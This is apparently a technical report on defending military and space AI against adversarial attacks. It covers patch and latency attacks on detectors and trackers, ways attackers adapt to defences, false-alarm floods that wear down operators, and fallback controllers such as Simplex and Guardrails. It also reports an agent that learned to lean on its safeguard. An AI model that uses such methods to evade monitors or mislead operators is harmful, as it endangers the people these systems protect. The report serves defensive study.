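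A similar mistake happened with more recent equipment in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile. The two aviators ejected. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. The sailors on watch did not know that their identification system was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The strike group's watch captain could have stopped the firing, but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that he or she gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, while the ship fired both missiles within about a minute.

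### Time pressure and false alarms

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people rely more on machines when hurried. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people comparing faces did. It also cites earlier work in which people were about 60% accurate when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% accurate when they had two seconds or more. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make people follow wrong AI advice more often, but it seemed to worsen the effect of that advice on their performance.

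*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that people depended more on the software under time pressure. The software was right only 85% of the time, and participants were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to depend on it. The researchers noted that earlier studies had applied much stronger time pressure. A Patriot crew had a minute to decide and had learned to trust its system, so it was probably closer to the conditions in which reliance grows.

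False alarms use up the time available for checking. The face-matching paper reports that people typically take five to six seconds to compare two faces without time pressure. An analyst who takes five seconds per alert can review 12 a minute. If an attacker causes 20 alerts a minute, 80 will be waiting after ten minutes. A genuine alert that arrives then will wait 6 minutes and 40 seconds if the analyst takes them in order, which is longer than the boost phase of a long-range missile.

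Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, describe military target-recognition software as typically set up to accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer targets. Such software may not save time. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, automatic cues in a simulated search for undersea threats slowed people down and at first increased false alarms, and they did not broadly improve performance.

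### When distrust takes a system out of use

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which frequent false alarms made operators respond to alarms more slowly and less often, an effect known as "cry wolf". An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms for days before the real attack. The software would then detect the real attack, but the operators might not act on it in time.

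Commanders can also respond to errors by restricting the whole system. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each engagement. Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the decision effectively disabled Patriot. The system had engaged every ballistic missile it was supposed to stop. It fired no more interceptors in that war, and by luck there were no more missiles to intercept. The restriction may still have been sensible, since thousands of friendly sorties were at risk, but an enemy that provoked it would have disabled the defence without tampering with its software.

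Closer human supervision has a similar drawback. Hawley warns that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on checking every decision. On quiet days they have too little to do, a problem an American general described to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have watched a reliable machine all day are slow to notice an error and take control. After the shootdowns, the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that their training was still too short.

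### Could opposing systems destabilise each other?

In his IEEE Spectrum essay, Danks compared military AI with automated trading. Trading programs that reacted to one another have caused sudden "flash crashes" in stock markets. He asked whether defence systems could produce similar feedback loops, but did not explain how such a loop would develop.

Suppose, in a simple model of escalation, that each side's system responds to an increase in the other's military readiness by raising its own side's readiness by 1.2 times as much. One full exchange then multiplies the increase by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and five exchanges multiply it by about six. If each side responds with only 0.8 times the increase, five exchanges shrink it to about a tenth. An adversarial attack could supply the first false signal, but the increases would grow only if the product of the two sides' multipliers were greater than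 1.

Some natural limits slow military forces but not markets. Missiles are scarce and take time to arrive, while a trading program can send another order almost immediately at little cost. But stock markets introduced rules to contain runaway trading, whereas two enemies have no shared authority that could suspend a battle.

The accident record contains little evidence that two opposing AIs would drive each other towards war in such a loop. The Defense Science Board describes a third incident from 2003, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the aircraft's crew mistook it for an enemy missile system. This was a mistake between friendly forces, and the board describes no chain of further attacks. Danks gives no military example of such a loop either.

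Danks's main claim is more modest and better supported. He argues that the greater danger is that adversarial attacks will give people a false picture of events, even if people still make the decisions. Intelligence agencies collect more data than analysts can examine, so AI has to filter it. Some sensors do the first filtering and may discard the original image, so analysts can't check it. His extreme example is nuclear war, where leaders might keep the launch decision for themselves but base it on warnings that AI helped produce.

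The Gettysburg shootdown shows that a false picture can lead people to fire. Equipment faults and poor coordination created that picture, so the case does not show how easily an attacker could create one. It does show that people in the loop need other reliable information, as well as time, to catch an error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked information. It had no direct link to its battalion headquarters because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The British inquiry concluded that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly.

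## Which defences resist an attack and still meet the deadline?

A defence takes time to run, so it can cause a missed deadline. The drone in the earlier example has 20 milliseconds of slack in each 100-millisecond cycle. A filter that removed every adversarial patch but took 50 milliseconds would make all the drone's outputs late, even when nobody was attacking.

### Training the detector to expect attacks

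Adversarial training avoids this problem because its cost falls before the mission. Developers attack their own model and train it on the altered images, looking for the model weights θ that

minimise E[ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ no larger than ε

where x is a training image, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change. The inner step finds the most damaging change for the current weights, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. The finished detector does the same number of calculations as before. The usual price is lower accuracy on normal images, and the method needs many labelled pictures, which are expensive to produce for aerial views.

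Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, adapted the idea to a detector with only 780 training images, all from a fixed camera above a street. Standard adversarial training was unstable on so little data. Instead of searching for the worst change, they pasted random patches onto the cars. They also blacked out everything outside the boxes around the cars so that the detector could not rely on the background. Training on blacked-out images alone caused many false detections, so they mixed in complete images in a last round of training.

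The table gives the detector's average confidence in the cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for a detection.

| Patch on the car's roof | Ordinary retraining | Patch detection, JPEG cleaning or smoothing | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.92 |
| Designed for the original detector | 0.36 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.73 |
| Designed for the retrained detector | 0.14 | 0.14–0.30 | 0.62 |

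ARMOR also resisted printed patches on real cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary retraining. But the strongest variant of the attack cut ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just under the threshold. Even without an attack, motion blur reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary retraining. That could matter on a fast or vibrating drone, although ARMOR scored 0.90 on normal drone footage of a car park and 0.71 under an informed attack.

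Shigol and colleagues recommend adversarial training for satellites, along with checks on incoming data and monitoring during operation. Adversarial training suits satellites because the extra computing it requires happens on the ground.

### Finding the patch or cleaning the image

Patch detectors search each image for an adversarial patch and remove it before the main model runs. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into squares 50 pixels wide and measures how much information each square shares with its neighbours. Squares that overlap a patch have unusually high values. A set of decision trees picks out the most unusual squares, and the software then simplifies them to weaken the patch's pattern while keeping most of the picture.

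A patch designed to hide people cut a detector's accuracy from 100% to 14.28%. With the PatchBlock defence, the detector reached an average precision of 92.86%. The last two percentages match 2 and 13 correct answers out of 14, so the test may have been very small.

The filter took 0.33 seconds per image on a laptop, 0.78 seconds on a Jetson Orin and 1.38 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, the type of computer in the Swedish strike drone. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider these times feasible for real-time use, which may be true for a surveillance camera. But a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover about 21 metres while the Orin Nano filtered one image.

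PatchBlock runs on the CPU while the detector runs on the GPU, so the system can work on several images at once, but each image must still pass through the filter before reaching the detector. On the laptop, the filter used an estimated 15.83 joules per batch of two to four images, or roughly 4 to 8 joules per image. A 10-watt drone computer uses that much energy in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

Finding a patch doesn't guarantee that the main detector will find the vehicle. In one ARMOR test, a rival patch detector found and masked a patch on a car, but the main detector still missed the car, perhaps because the mask covered much of the roof. Woo and Lee cite a benchmark that supports this, and conclude that developers should measure how many objects the main detector recovers.

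Input cleaning changes the whole image without looking for a patch. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail that an attack may depend on. It takes little computation, and many cameras already do it. But designers make vehicle patches smooth so that they still work when printed and seen from a distance, and smooth patterns also survive compression. In the ARMOR tests, JPEG cleaning did little to restore the model's confidence.

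Cleaning has worked better against the faint patterns that create phantom boxes. *Latency NMS Attacks* reports that all three defences it tested worked. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report that one of these, which uses an image generator to remove the pattern, cut the number of reported objects from between 152 and 300 to the normal 5. JPEG compression did almost as well on the same detector but left 64 reported objects on another. The survey also cites a test in which resizing the input cut the time an attacked detector spent on non-maximum suppression (NMS) by 90%.

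Some defences are too slow for a moving vehicle. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of each frame, sometimes thousands, and combines the answers. At 30 milliseconds each, 1,000 runs would take 30 seconds.

### Why a defence needs an informed attacker

An attacker who knows about a cleaning step can include it in the optimisation. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful slope to follow, but the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the slope. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average over many random draws, as patch designers do over viewing angles.

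A defence that looks effective can become useless once attackers take it into account. Gu and colleagues describe a test of twelve methods for cleaning images, including JPEG compression, added noise and random resizing. The attack made a small device send images to a remote server instead of processing them itself. When the attackers allowed for the cleaning, the device again sent at least 99.8% of the images to the server, whichever method it used. In another study, detectors of prompts that cause runaway reasoning missed more than 98% of the attacks.

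PatchBlock has not passed such a test. Its designers assume that the attacker knows the defence, but they used standard published patches, which were not designed to evade it. The ARMOR comparison was also a weaker test of the rival defences than its label "defence-aware" suggests. The attackers optimised the patch against the underlying retrained detector without accounting for the filters, and the filters still failed.

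Secrecy is no substitute for such tests, because an enemy who captures a drone may recover its defences along with its model.

### Checking one sensor against another

Software can compare detections from two sensors, because an attack that fools one may fail against the other. The designer has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree.

Suppose an attacker can hide a vehicle from the camera 80% of the time and from a thermal camera 50% of the time, independently. Suppose the attacker can also make a false target appear on the camera 80% of the time and on the thermal camera 5% of the time.

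| Rule | Real vehicle missed | False target accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 80% | 80% |
| Accept if either sensor detects it | 40% | 81% |
| Accept only if both detect it | 90% | 4% |

Neither rule improves both results. A surveillance drone might accept a detection from either sensor because people can review it later. A weapon might require both sensors to agree, even though it would then miss more real targets.

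Cross-checks have worked well in narrow tests, such as the earlier test that compared lidar with inertial sensors. They can also use old data. A defence by Gu and colleagues compares a traffic sign with earlier Street View pictures of the same place, and it defeated every attack in their tests. An army could check a bridge against old satellite pictures in the same way, but not a tank, because tanks move.

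Woo and Lee suggest checking whether detections stay consistent from one video frame to the next. This adds little computation because the tracker already links the frames. It could catch a patch that works only from certain heights, but it would miss a pattern that works in every frame.

A second sensor adds weight, uses power and needs its own processing. If the drone ran a second 30-millisecond detector on the same computer, its chain would take 110 milliseconds instead of 80 and miss the deadline. A second computer would avoid most of that delay but use more of the battery. The sensors may also take measurements at different times. If a radar updates ten times a second, the software might have to wait up to 100 milliseconds for a matching measurement, or compare the camera image with an older radar measurement.

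### Budgeting for the slowest case

To guarantee that a system meets its deadline, engineers need to know each stage's worst-case execution time, the longest that stage can take on any input. They then check that the total fits within the deadline.

Timing a system on normal inputs can greatly underestimate how long it takes under attack. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the 43-fold tracker slowdown mentioned earlier. An engineer who had allowed ten times the normal tracking time would still have needed about four times as much. The slowest run under a known attack is not a safe limit either, because another attack might slow the system further. A proof that the system will meet its deadline must also cover the hardware, and graphics processors are difficult to analyse because their speed depends on memory traffic, clock speed and whatever else is running.

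Designers can make the time budget easier to calculate by choosing models that do the same work for every input. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) filled images with up to 100 objects and found that the running time of two detectors without NMS barely changed, even on a small Jetson computer. However, such a model does its full work even on an empty scene, and it does not protect the tracker, as the TrackFlood attack showed.

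A watchdog timer handles tasks that run longer than budgeted. It starts when a task starts, and stops or restarts the task if it exceeds a set limit. That limit has to leave time for a safe response. If the drone has a 100-millisecond deadline and needs 10 milliseconds to respond safely, the timer must expire by 90 milliseconds. A watchdog doesn't supply the missing answer, though, and an attacker who can trigger it in every frame can keep the system from ever producing one.

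Some algorithms can return a usable partial answer when time runs out. An interceptor allocator could assign one interceptor to each threat, then add second shots where they help most, so that it always has a workable plan. NMS could also stop early, because it picks the highest-scoring box first. Keeping only K of n boxes would take about K × n comparisons after sorting, instead of up to about n²/2. Much of the software in use processes every box before discarding the excess, which saves no time. The quality of a partial answer also depends on what is processed first, and an attacker may be able to give phantom boxes the highest scores.

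Engineers can also reserve a processor for critical tasks, so that an overloaded tracker cannot take processor time from the flight controller. But separate processors may still share memory. Wang and colleagues found that latency attacks were more effective on a powerful graphics processor in a shared cloud than on a desktop card with one user, and they attributed the difference to competition for memory bandwidth.

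Reserving capacity can also hurt legitimate users. Gu and colleagues describe a server that kept capacity for registered users and limited everyone else. When an attacker flooded it with requests from many fake identities, an overall limit on unregistered traffic cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unregistered users, up from 2.8%. Allied drones that joined a network without registering could lose service in the same way.

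### Where to put a cap

An admission cap limits how many items enter a stage, while an emission cap limits how many leave it. If the stage's work depends on how many items enter, only the admission cap protects it.

Suppose an attack produces 20,000 boxes that hardly overlap, and the NMS software compares almost every pair:

| Limit | Boxes entering NMS | Pairs compared | Boxes reaching the tracker |
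|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | About 200 million | Up to 20,000 |
| Emission cap of 300 | 20,000 | About 200 million | 300 |
| Admission cap of 1,000 | 1,000 | About 500,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | About 500,000 | 300 |

The emission cap protects the tracker from a flood of new boxes but leaves NMS as slow as before. One of the successful defences in *Latency NMS Attacks* lowered the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10, and the number leaving NMS fell to between 6 and 8. According to Gu and colleagues, this was an emission cap, so the result does not show that NMS became faster. They found no published test of how an admission cap changes NMS time under attack.

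A language model's token limit works as both kinds of cap because each token that leaves the model also takes one step of work.

A cap on the number of detected objects doesn't have to recognise an attack, so an attacker cannot evade it by disguising the attack, as they might with a patch detector. But it also discards real objects whenever a scene contains more of them than the cap allows. A cap of 10 would be dangerously low for a drone watching a convoy of 30 lorries, because it would discard at least 20 of them.

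### Training a detector to suit its computer

Another way to protect NMS is to train the detector to produce fewer phantom boxes. Wang and colleagues first worked out how many boxes a given computer could handle in time, using the condition

α × C² / S + β × C / B < T − T₀

where C is the number of boxes entering NMS, S is the speed at which the computer compares them, and B is the rate at which it moves data between its processors. T is the time available per frame, T₀ is the time the neural network takes, and α and β are scaling factors.

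They then used adversarial training until attacked images produced fewer boxes, on average, than this limit. They concentrated the training on the background because phantom boxes appear more easily there than on real objects.

On a Jetson Orin NX, this restored the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. It did not slow the detector noticeably in normal use. In one comparison, an unattacked image took 20.0 milliseconds after the training and 19.2 before. Accuracy suffered more, as these mean average precision (mAP) scores for the YOLOv5s detector show:

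| Test images | Normal, before training | Normal, after training | Attacked, before training | Attacked, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 73.3% | 68.9% | 4.5% | 53.3% |
| Driving scenes | 50.7% | 34.6% | 4.7% | 26.5% |

The driving scenes contained many small objects, and the detector lost almost a third of its normal accuracy on them. Vehicles in aerial images are often small too, so a drone's detector might lose a similar share of its accuracy.

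The training is also not worthwhile for every detector. The same attack slowed the newer YOLOv8s only from 18.2 to 21.7 milliseconds on this computer. Training removed that delay but lowered normal accuracy on driving scenes from 53.4% to 39.3%. The limit also applies to the average number of boxes, so a particular image could still exceed it.

### TrackShield

TrackShield protects the tracker, where false objects can build up even if the detector has an emission cap. It was designed for ByteTrack, a popular tracker that matches objects with new boxes in three steps per frame. Before each step, TrackShield limits the number of objects and boxes. In the main test, the limits allowed at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 comparisons per frame, however many false objects the attacker created.

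These caps are always on. A separate monitor checks for unusual changes, such as a sudden rise in the number of tracked objects. It uses counts instead of running times because overheating could also slow the computer and cause a false alarm. When the monitor detects a problem, TrackShield limits the number of new tracks. If the problem continues, it deletes tracks that show at least two of three warning signs: they are very new, have few matches or have low confidence.

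Gu and colleagues tested TrackShield against the SlowTrack attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, using street video. They did not limit how visible the attack's changes to the images could be.

| Situation | Average objects in memory | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| No attack, TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
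| Attack, monitor's responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone removed most of the delay, but the system still missed its deadline in four frames out of five. The whole chain normally took about 39 of the available 50 milliseconds, so a few more milliseconds in the tracker determined whether it finished on time. The researchers chose a 50-millisecond deadline because the chain could not meet the common 33-millisecond one even without an attack.

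TrackShield did not restore the tracker's accuracy. In a separate accuracy test, the attacked tracker without a defence missed 8,263 of 12,075 real object positions and reported about 190,000 false ones. With TrackShield, it reported only 36 false positions but missed 12,047 real ones, or 99.8%. This is partly because TrackShield's deletion rule removes every new track while the alarm lasts, since each is very recent and has few matches. The older tracks gradually stop matching and expire.

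A drone with this defence would therefore receive an almost empty list of objects on time, which is dangerous if the next stage treats the list as meaning that the area is clear. Gu and colleagues argue that a timely but poor output at least gives other safeguards a chance to respond. The monitor could help, since at its default setting it raised an alarm in 94.8% of attacked frames and 5.2% of normal ones. At 30 frames per second, however, that would produce more than one false alarm per second, so the next stage would have to wait for several alarms in a row.

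Without an attack, the monitor's default setting lowered a standard tracking score slightly, from 57.57 to 56.51. A more sensitive setting lowered it to 17.43 because the monitor flagged ordinary scenes as attacks.

TrackShield made tracking 23 to 27 times faster under attack in the six street scenes where the attack worked. In a seventh, more crowded scene, the attack barely increased the number of tracked objects, but TrackShield cut that number to less than a tenth of normal, so the defence probably did more harm there than the attack.

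The caps also cannot limit work done before they apply. When the researchers adapted TrackShield to a tracker that compares objects' appearance as well as their positions, tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, which is still far too slow for a moving vehicle. The appearance comparison took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds because it processed every phantom before the caps applied. An attacker who knew about TrackShield could target such unprotected steps, but the researchers did not test an attack designed to get around it.

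### When the discarded object is the target

A cap between the detector and the tracker would reduce that earlier work. In their TrackFlood study, Gu and colleagues tested a cap that passed on only the detections with the highest confidence, up to a fixed number per frame. The results below are for the RT-DETR detector under the weaker, hard-to-see attack.

| Limit per frame | Detections kept without an attack | Slowdown under attack |
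|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.08× |
| 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| 10 | 42% | 1.01× |

The strictest limit removed an 8% slowdown, which had caused no missed deadlines with this tracker, but discarded 58% of normal detections. The trade-off was better for YOLO26, which outputs fewer detections. A limit of 10 kept 95% of them and reduced the slowdown from 1.17× to 1.10×. The researchers did not test the cap against their strongest attack, which did cause missed deadlines. They also counted detections without checking which were correct, so some of the discarded ones may have been mistakes.

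These percentages understate the loss for a military system. Detectors tend to be least confident about objects that are distant, partly hidden or camouflaged, and an enemy vehicle may be all three. A cap that ranks objects by confidence would discard such a vehicle before a clearly visible civilian lorry. It might discard the vehicle in frame after frame, so the tracker would never start following it. An attacker who knew about the cap could try to make the detector more confident about phantoms than about the real target.

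Discarding a single object can decide the outcome for a missile defence, because the defender would not fire at it, as in the earlier example of a real missile mistaken for a decoy.

Designers could rank objects by the threat they pose instead of by confidence, for instance by putting those heading towards a defended site first. They could also reserve places for objects the system already tracks, though this would not help with a missile that has just appeared. Whatever the rule, the software should report how many objects it discarded, so that later stages do not process a shortened list as if it were complete.

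### Why no defence covers the whole chain

Gu and colleagues found no defence that kept a whole chain within its limits under attack. They looked for tests that sent an attack through at least two different kinds of stage and measured both the computing work and a final outcome, such as missed deadlines or completed missions. TrackShield came closest because its designers timed the whole chain, but its guarantee covers only the matching steps in the tracker.

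Limiting each stage separately does not guarantee that the whole chain meets its deadline. If each of the drone's five stages had a limit of 25 milliseconds, an attacker could keep every stage within its limit and still make the chain take 125 milliseconds. The designer has to divide the 100 milliseconds among the stages in advance and include the work between them, such as sorting boxes and copying data. A limit on the number of items also has to be converted into a time limit, which is hard to prove when stages share a processor or memory.

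Combining defences might close some of the gaps. A cap before the tracker could limit the appearance comparisons that TrackShield did not prevent, while TrackShield stopped false objects from building up inside the tracker. Both teams describe the two methods as complementary, but neither has published a test of them together. Such a test would also need to count the real objects that survived both caps, because a system that reports no objects can still meet every deadline.

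## What can take over when the AI cannot be trusted?

With the TrackShield defence, an attacked tracker can deliver an almost empty list of objects on time, and the vehicle still has to act. Designers therefore often add a fallback controller, a simpler program they understand well enough to trust to control the vehicle without the AI. It may not finish the mission, but it can keep the vehicle intact until the AI recovers or a person takes over.

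### Switching to a simpler controller

The standard design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. An advanced controller, which can be a neural network, normally steers the vehicle, while a simple controller stands by. A monitor predicts where each of the advanced controller's commands would lead. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, give the switching rule, which in words is

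command sent = the AI's command, if the predicted path stays in the safe set; otherwise the backup controller's command

The safe set contains every state (such as a combination of position and speed) that satisfies all the safety limits. For switching to work, the backup controller should be able to recover from every state in the set. A spacecraft 10 centimetres from a satellite and approaching at full speed has not collided yet, but its thrusters may be too weak to stop it in time. The monitor has to switch to the backup while recovery is still possible, which can be well before anything looks wrong.

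Simplex lets designers use an AI they cannot fully verify, as long as they can verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switch. Verifying the AI itself is much harder. Hobbs and colleagues worked with researchers at Stanford who proved that one neural network would always dock a simulated spacecraft, and never crash it, from any starting point in a bounded region. The spacecraft moved in only two dimensions, and the method does not yet work for networks with many inputs or for complicated motion.

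### How far ahead must the monitor switch?

In 2005, after a series of faults, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with the satellite it was meant to approach. Nobody had attacked it, but the collision shows why a docking spacecraft needs a way to stop.

Suppose a chaser approaches a satellite at 0.1 metres per second and can brake at 0.005 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is v²/(2a) = 0.1²/(2 × 0.005) = 1.0 metre. The chaser also keeps moving while the monitor detects the problem and hands over to the backup controller.

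| Approach speed | Time to switch | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 2 s | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 10 s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.05 m/s | 10 s | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.75 m |

If the designers assume that switching to the backup controller takes two seconds, they can let the AI steer until the chaser is 1.2 metres from the satellite. If a latency attack then stretches the switch to ten seconds, the chaser has only 0.2 metres left when it starts to brake. It hits the satellite at 0.089 metres per second, almost its full speed, even though the backup controller works perfectly.

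Approaching at half the speed would solve this problem. Even with the ten-second delay, the chaser would stop within 0.75 metres. The approach would take twice as long, which matters little for most repairs in orbit but would be unacceptable for an interceptor.

### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, the general name for checking an AI's commands during operation and replacing unsafe ones. Another form changes each command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem, which for a single limit is

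minimise ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

u_AI is the command the AI wants, u is the command the vehicle carries out, and h is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. dh/dt is how fast the margin would change under the command u. The function α(h) is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but at the edge it may not shrink at all. A vehicle that starts inside the safe set then stays inside, provided that its measurements and model are right and that its thrusters are strong enough to carry out the corrected command.

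In the docking example, the margin is the distance to the satellite minus the braking distance. If α(h) is 0.1 × h per second, the condition gives the following limits for a chaser moving at 0.1 metres per second, ignoring any delay:

| Distance to the satellite | Margin | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | Accelerate at up to 0.005 m/s² |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | Coast, but not speed up |
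| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | Brake at 0.0025 m/s² or harder |
| 1.0 m | 0 | Brake at the full 0.005 m/s² |

The AI can keep approaching under these limits as long as it slows down in time. A Simplex monitor would leave the AI in control until the last safe moment and then take over completely, which would probably end the approach. Correction preserves more of the mission, but it works only if engineers can express the margin as a suitable mathematical function. Hobbs and colleagues used switching for limits that do not fit that form, such as a cap on total fuel use.

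### Evidence from satellites

Their work was part of Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a three-year programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The team trained neural networks to fly one satellite around another and inspect it, then added run-time assurance that could enforce 14 limits at once, including limits on collisions, speed, battery charge and temperature. Limits can conflict, for instance when the solar panels need sunlight but a sensitive camera must not face the Sun, so the team designed an interface that lets an operator rank them.

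The networks and most versions of the run-time assurance took well under 2 milliseconds in the slowest run observed on commercial and radiation-tolerant spacecraft processors. The team planned to run the controller up to ten times a second, so this would use less than 2% of each cycle. The software took longer when the AI's commands were unsafe, so an attack on the AI would also slow the check on it. The measured times leave plenty of room for this delay, although they are not a proven worst case.

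STARS also found that when an AI was trained together with its safeguard and was not penalized when the safeguard stepped in, it learned to rely on the safeguard instead of flying safely by itself. If an attacker disabled the safeguard, the satellite would depend on an AI that had never learned to avoid a collision. The team tested its software in simulations and on small drones that imitated satellites in a laboratory, but not in orbit.

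*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a German team, using a simpler safeguard, carried out the first successful test of an AI attitude controller in space on 30 October 2025. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns by changing the speed of three small wheels. In the first test, the AI turned it to within 1° of the target attitude in 114 seconds. On 17 December, an improved version completed seven turns in a 15-minute session, each taking 44 to 96 seconds.

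A monitor called the Safety Cage ran alongside the controller and checked it against fixed limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the satellite | 20° per second about each axis |
| Wheel speed | 1,500 rpm for two wheels, 700 rpm for the third |
| Change in wheel speed | 100 rpm per second |
| Length of an experiment | 15 minutes |

If a value exceeds its limit, the InnoCube satellite switches off the AI and stops sending commands to its wheels. It does not hand over to its conventional controller. Doing nothing is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and gains power even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on only one side might run out of power if it did the same.

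The AI had trained without a limit on rotation, so the team retrained it with a penalty for rotating faster than 10° per second, to keep it well away from the cage's limit. The STARS results suggest this remedy. The tests show that an AI can work within simple limits in orbit, but not that those limits would stop an attacker, because nobody attacked the satellite during them.

An earlier European experiment, HOPAS, did not get this far. Its AI was meant to adjust the commands of a conventional controller on a small satellite, which would have limited the AI's influence. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), the orbital tests ran the supporting software but never the AI. The survey also describes a study of spacecraft re-entry in which a hybrid controller did better in conditions not used in training. Attacks often put an AI in such conditions,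 but the study did not test an attack.

### Evidence from aircraft

Hitting the ground has killed more F-16 pilots than any other cause, and fighter aircraft already use an automatic fallback to prevent it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system needs no response from the pilot, so it helps when high g-forces have made the pilot faint or lose orientation. It would work the same way if an AI were flying.

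Singletary and colleagues wanted a gentler system that could also enforce other limits. Their software, Guardrails, constantly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest safety margin along that simulated path is h. The software then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

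λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre takes over. The constant β determines how abruptly λ rises.

The simulation matters because a fast aircraft needs a lot of room to turn. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, its turning radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft heading straight for the edge of its permitted airspace would have to start turning at least that far away.

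In September 2024 the team tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights, even when the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to fly above 22,700 feet and then below 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. In another, the pilot kept trying to roll towards forbidden airspace for about 25 seconds while the software held the aircraft parallel to the boundary.

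The limits on g-force held less strictly. The pilot should have felt no more than 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded that by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft responded differently from the simplified model. The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude floor as control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the software. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less control.

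A pilot who deliberately breaks limits is a reasonable stand-in for an AI that sends bad commands. But the X-62A's sensors were working normally, and the test did not include false measurements or delays. A human flew the aircraft throughout, although it can also fly under AI control.

### What different missions can fall back on

A good fallback depends on what the vehicle can safely do without the AI, and each option has its own needs and costs:

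| Fallback | Typical use | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mode | Satellite with a fault | Power and a working radio | Work lost until operators respond |
| Parking orbit around the target | Docking or inspection | A reliable position to enter the orbit | A delayed approach |
| Rule-based beam allocation | Communications satellite | Inputs the attacker has not changed | Some capacity |
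| Loiter | Surveillance drone | Position, battery and safe airspace | Flying time and exposure |
| Return | Reusable drone | Navigation and enough battery | The rest of the mission |
| Abort | Strike drone or interceptor | A safe place to divert or a way to disarm | Often the weapon |
| Handover to a person | Any vehicle with a link | A link, an operator and time | Delay |

In safe mode, a satellite typically points its solar panels at the Sun and tries to contact the ground. Hobbs and colleagues call this a rudimentary form of run-time assurance, because it protects the satellite but abandons the mission. If operators need three 94-minute orbits to find the fault, the satellite loses nearly five hours of work.

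STARS developed a less disruptive fallback. The chaser can enter an elliptical path around the target satellite and wait there, without using fuel or hitting the target, until it can resume the inspection. STARS also requires the chaser to choose approaches that would miss the target if the chaser's thrusters failed. This protection keeps working even if an attack disables every onboard computer, because it depends only on the orbit.

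A simple beam scheduler protects users only if it ignores demand that an attacker can create. The one in the JANUS simulation does not, but a fixed rota would. With five beams and 19 cells, a rota could serve every cell at least once every four decisions, or 80 milliseconds, well before the satellite discards waiting data at 300 milliseconds. But it would waste beams on empty cells, so operators would probably want to use it only during an attack.

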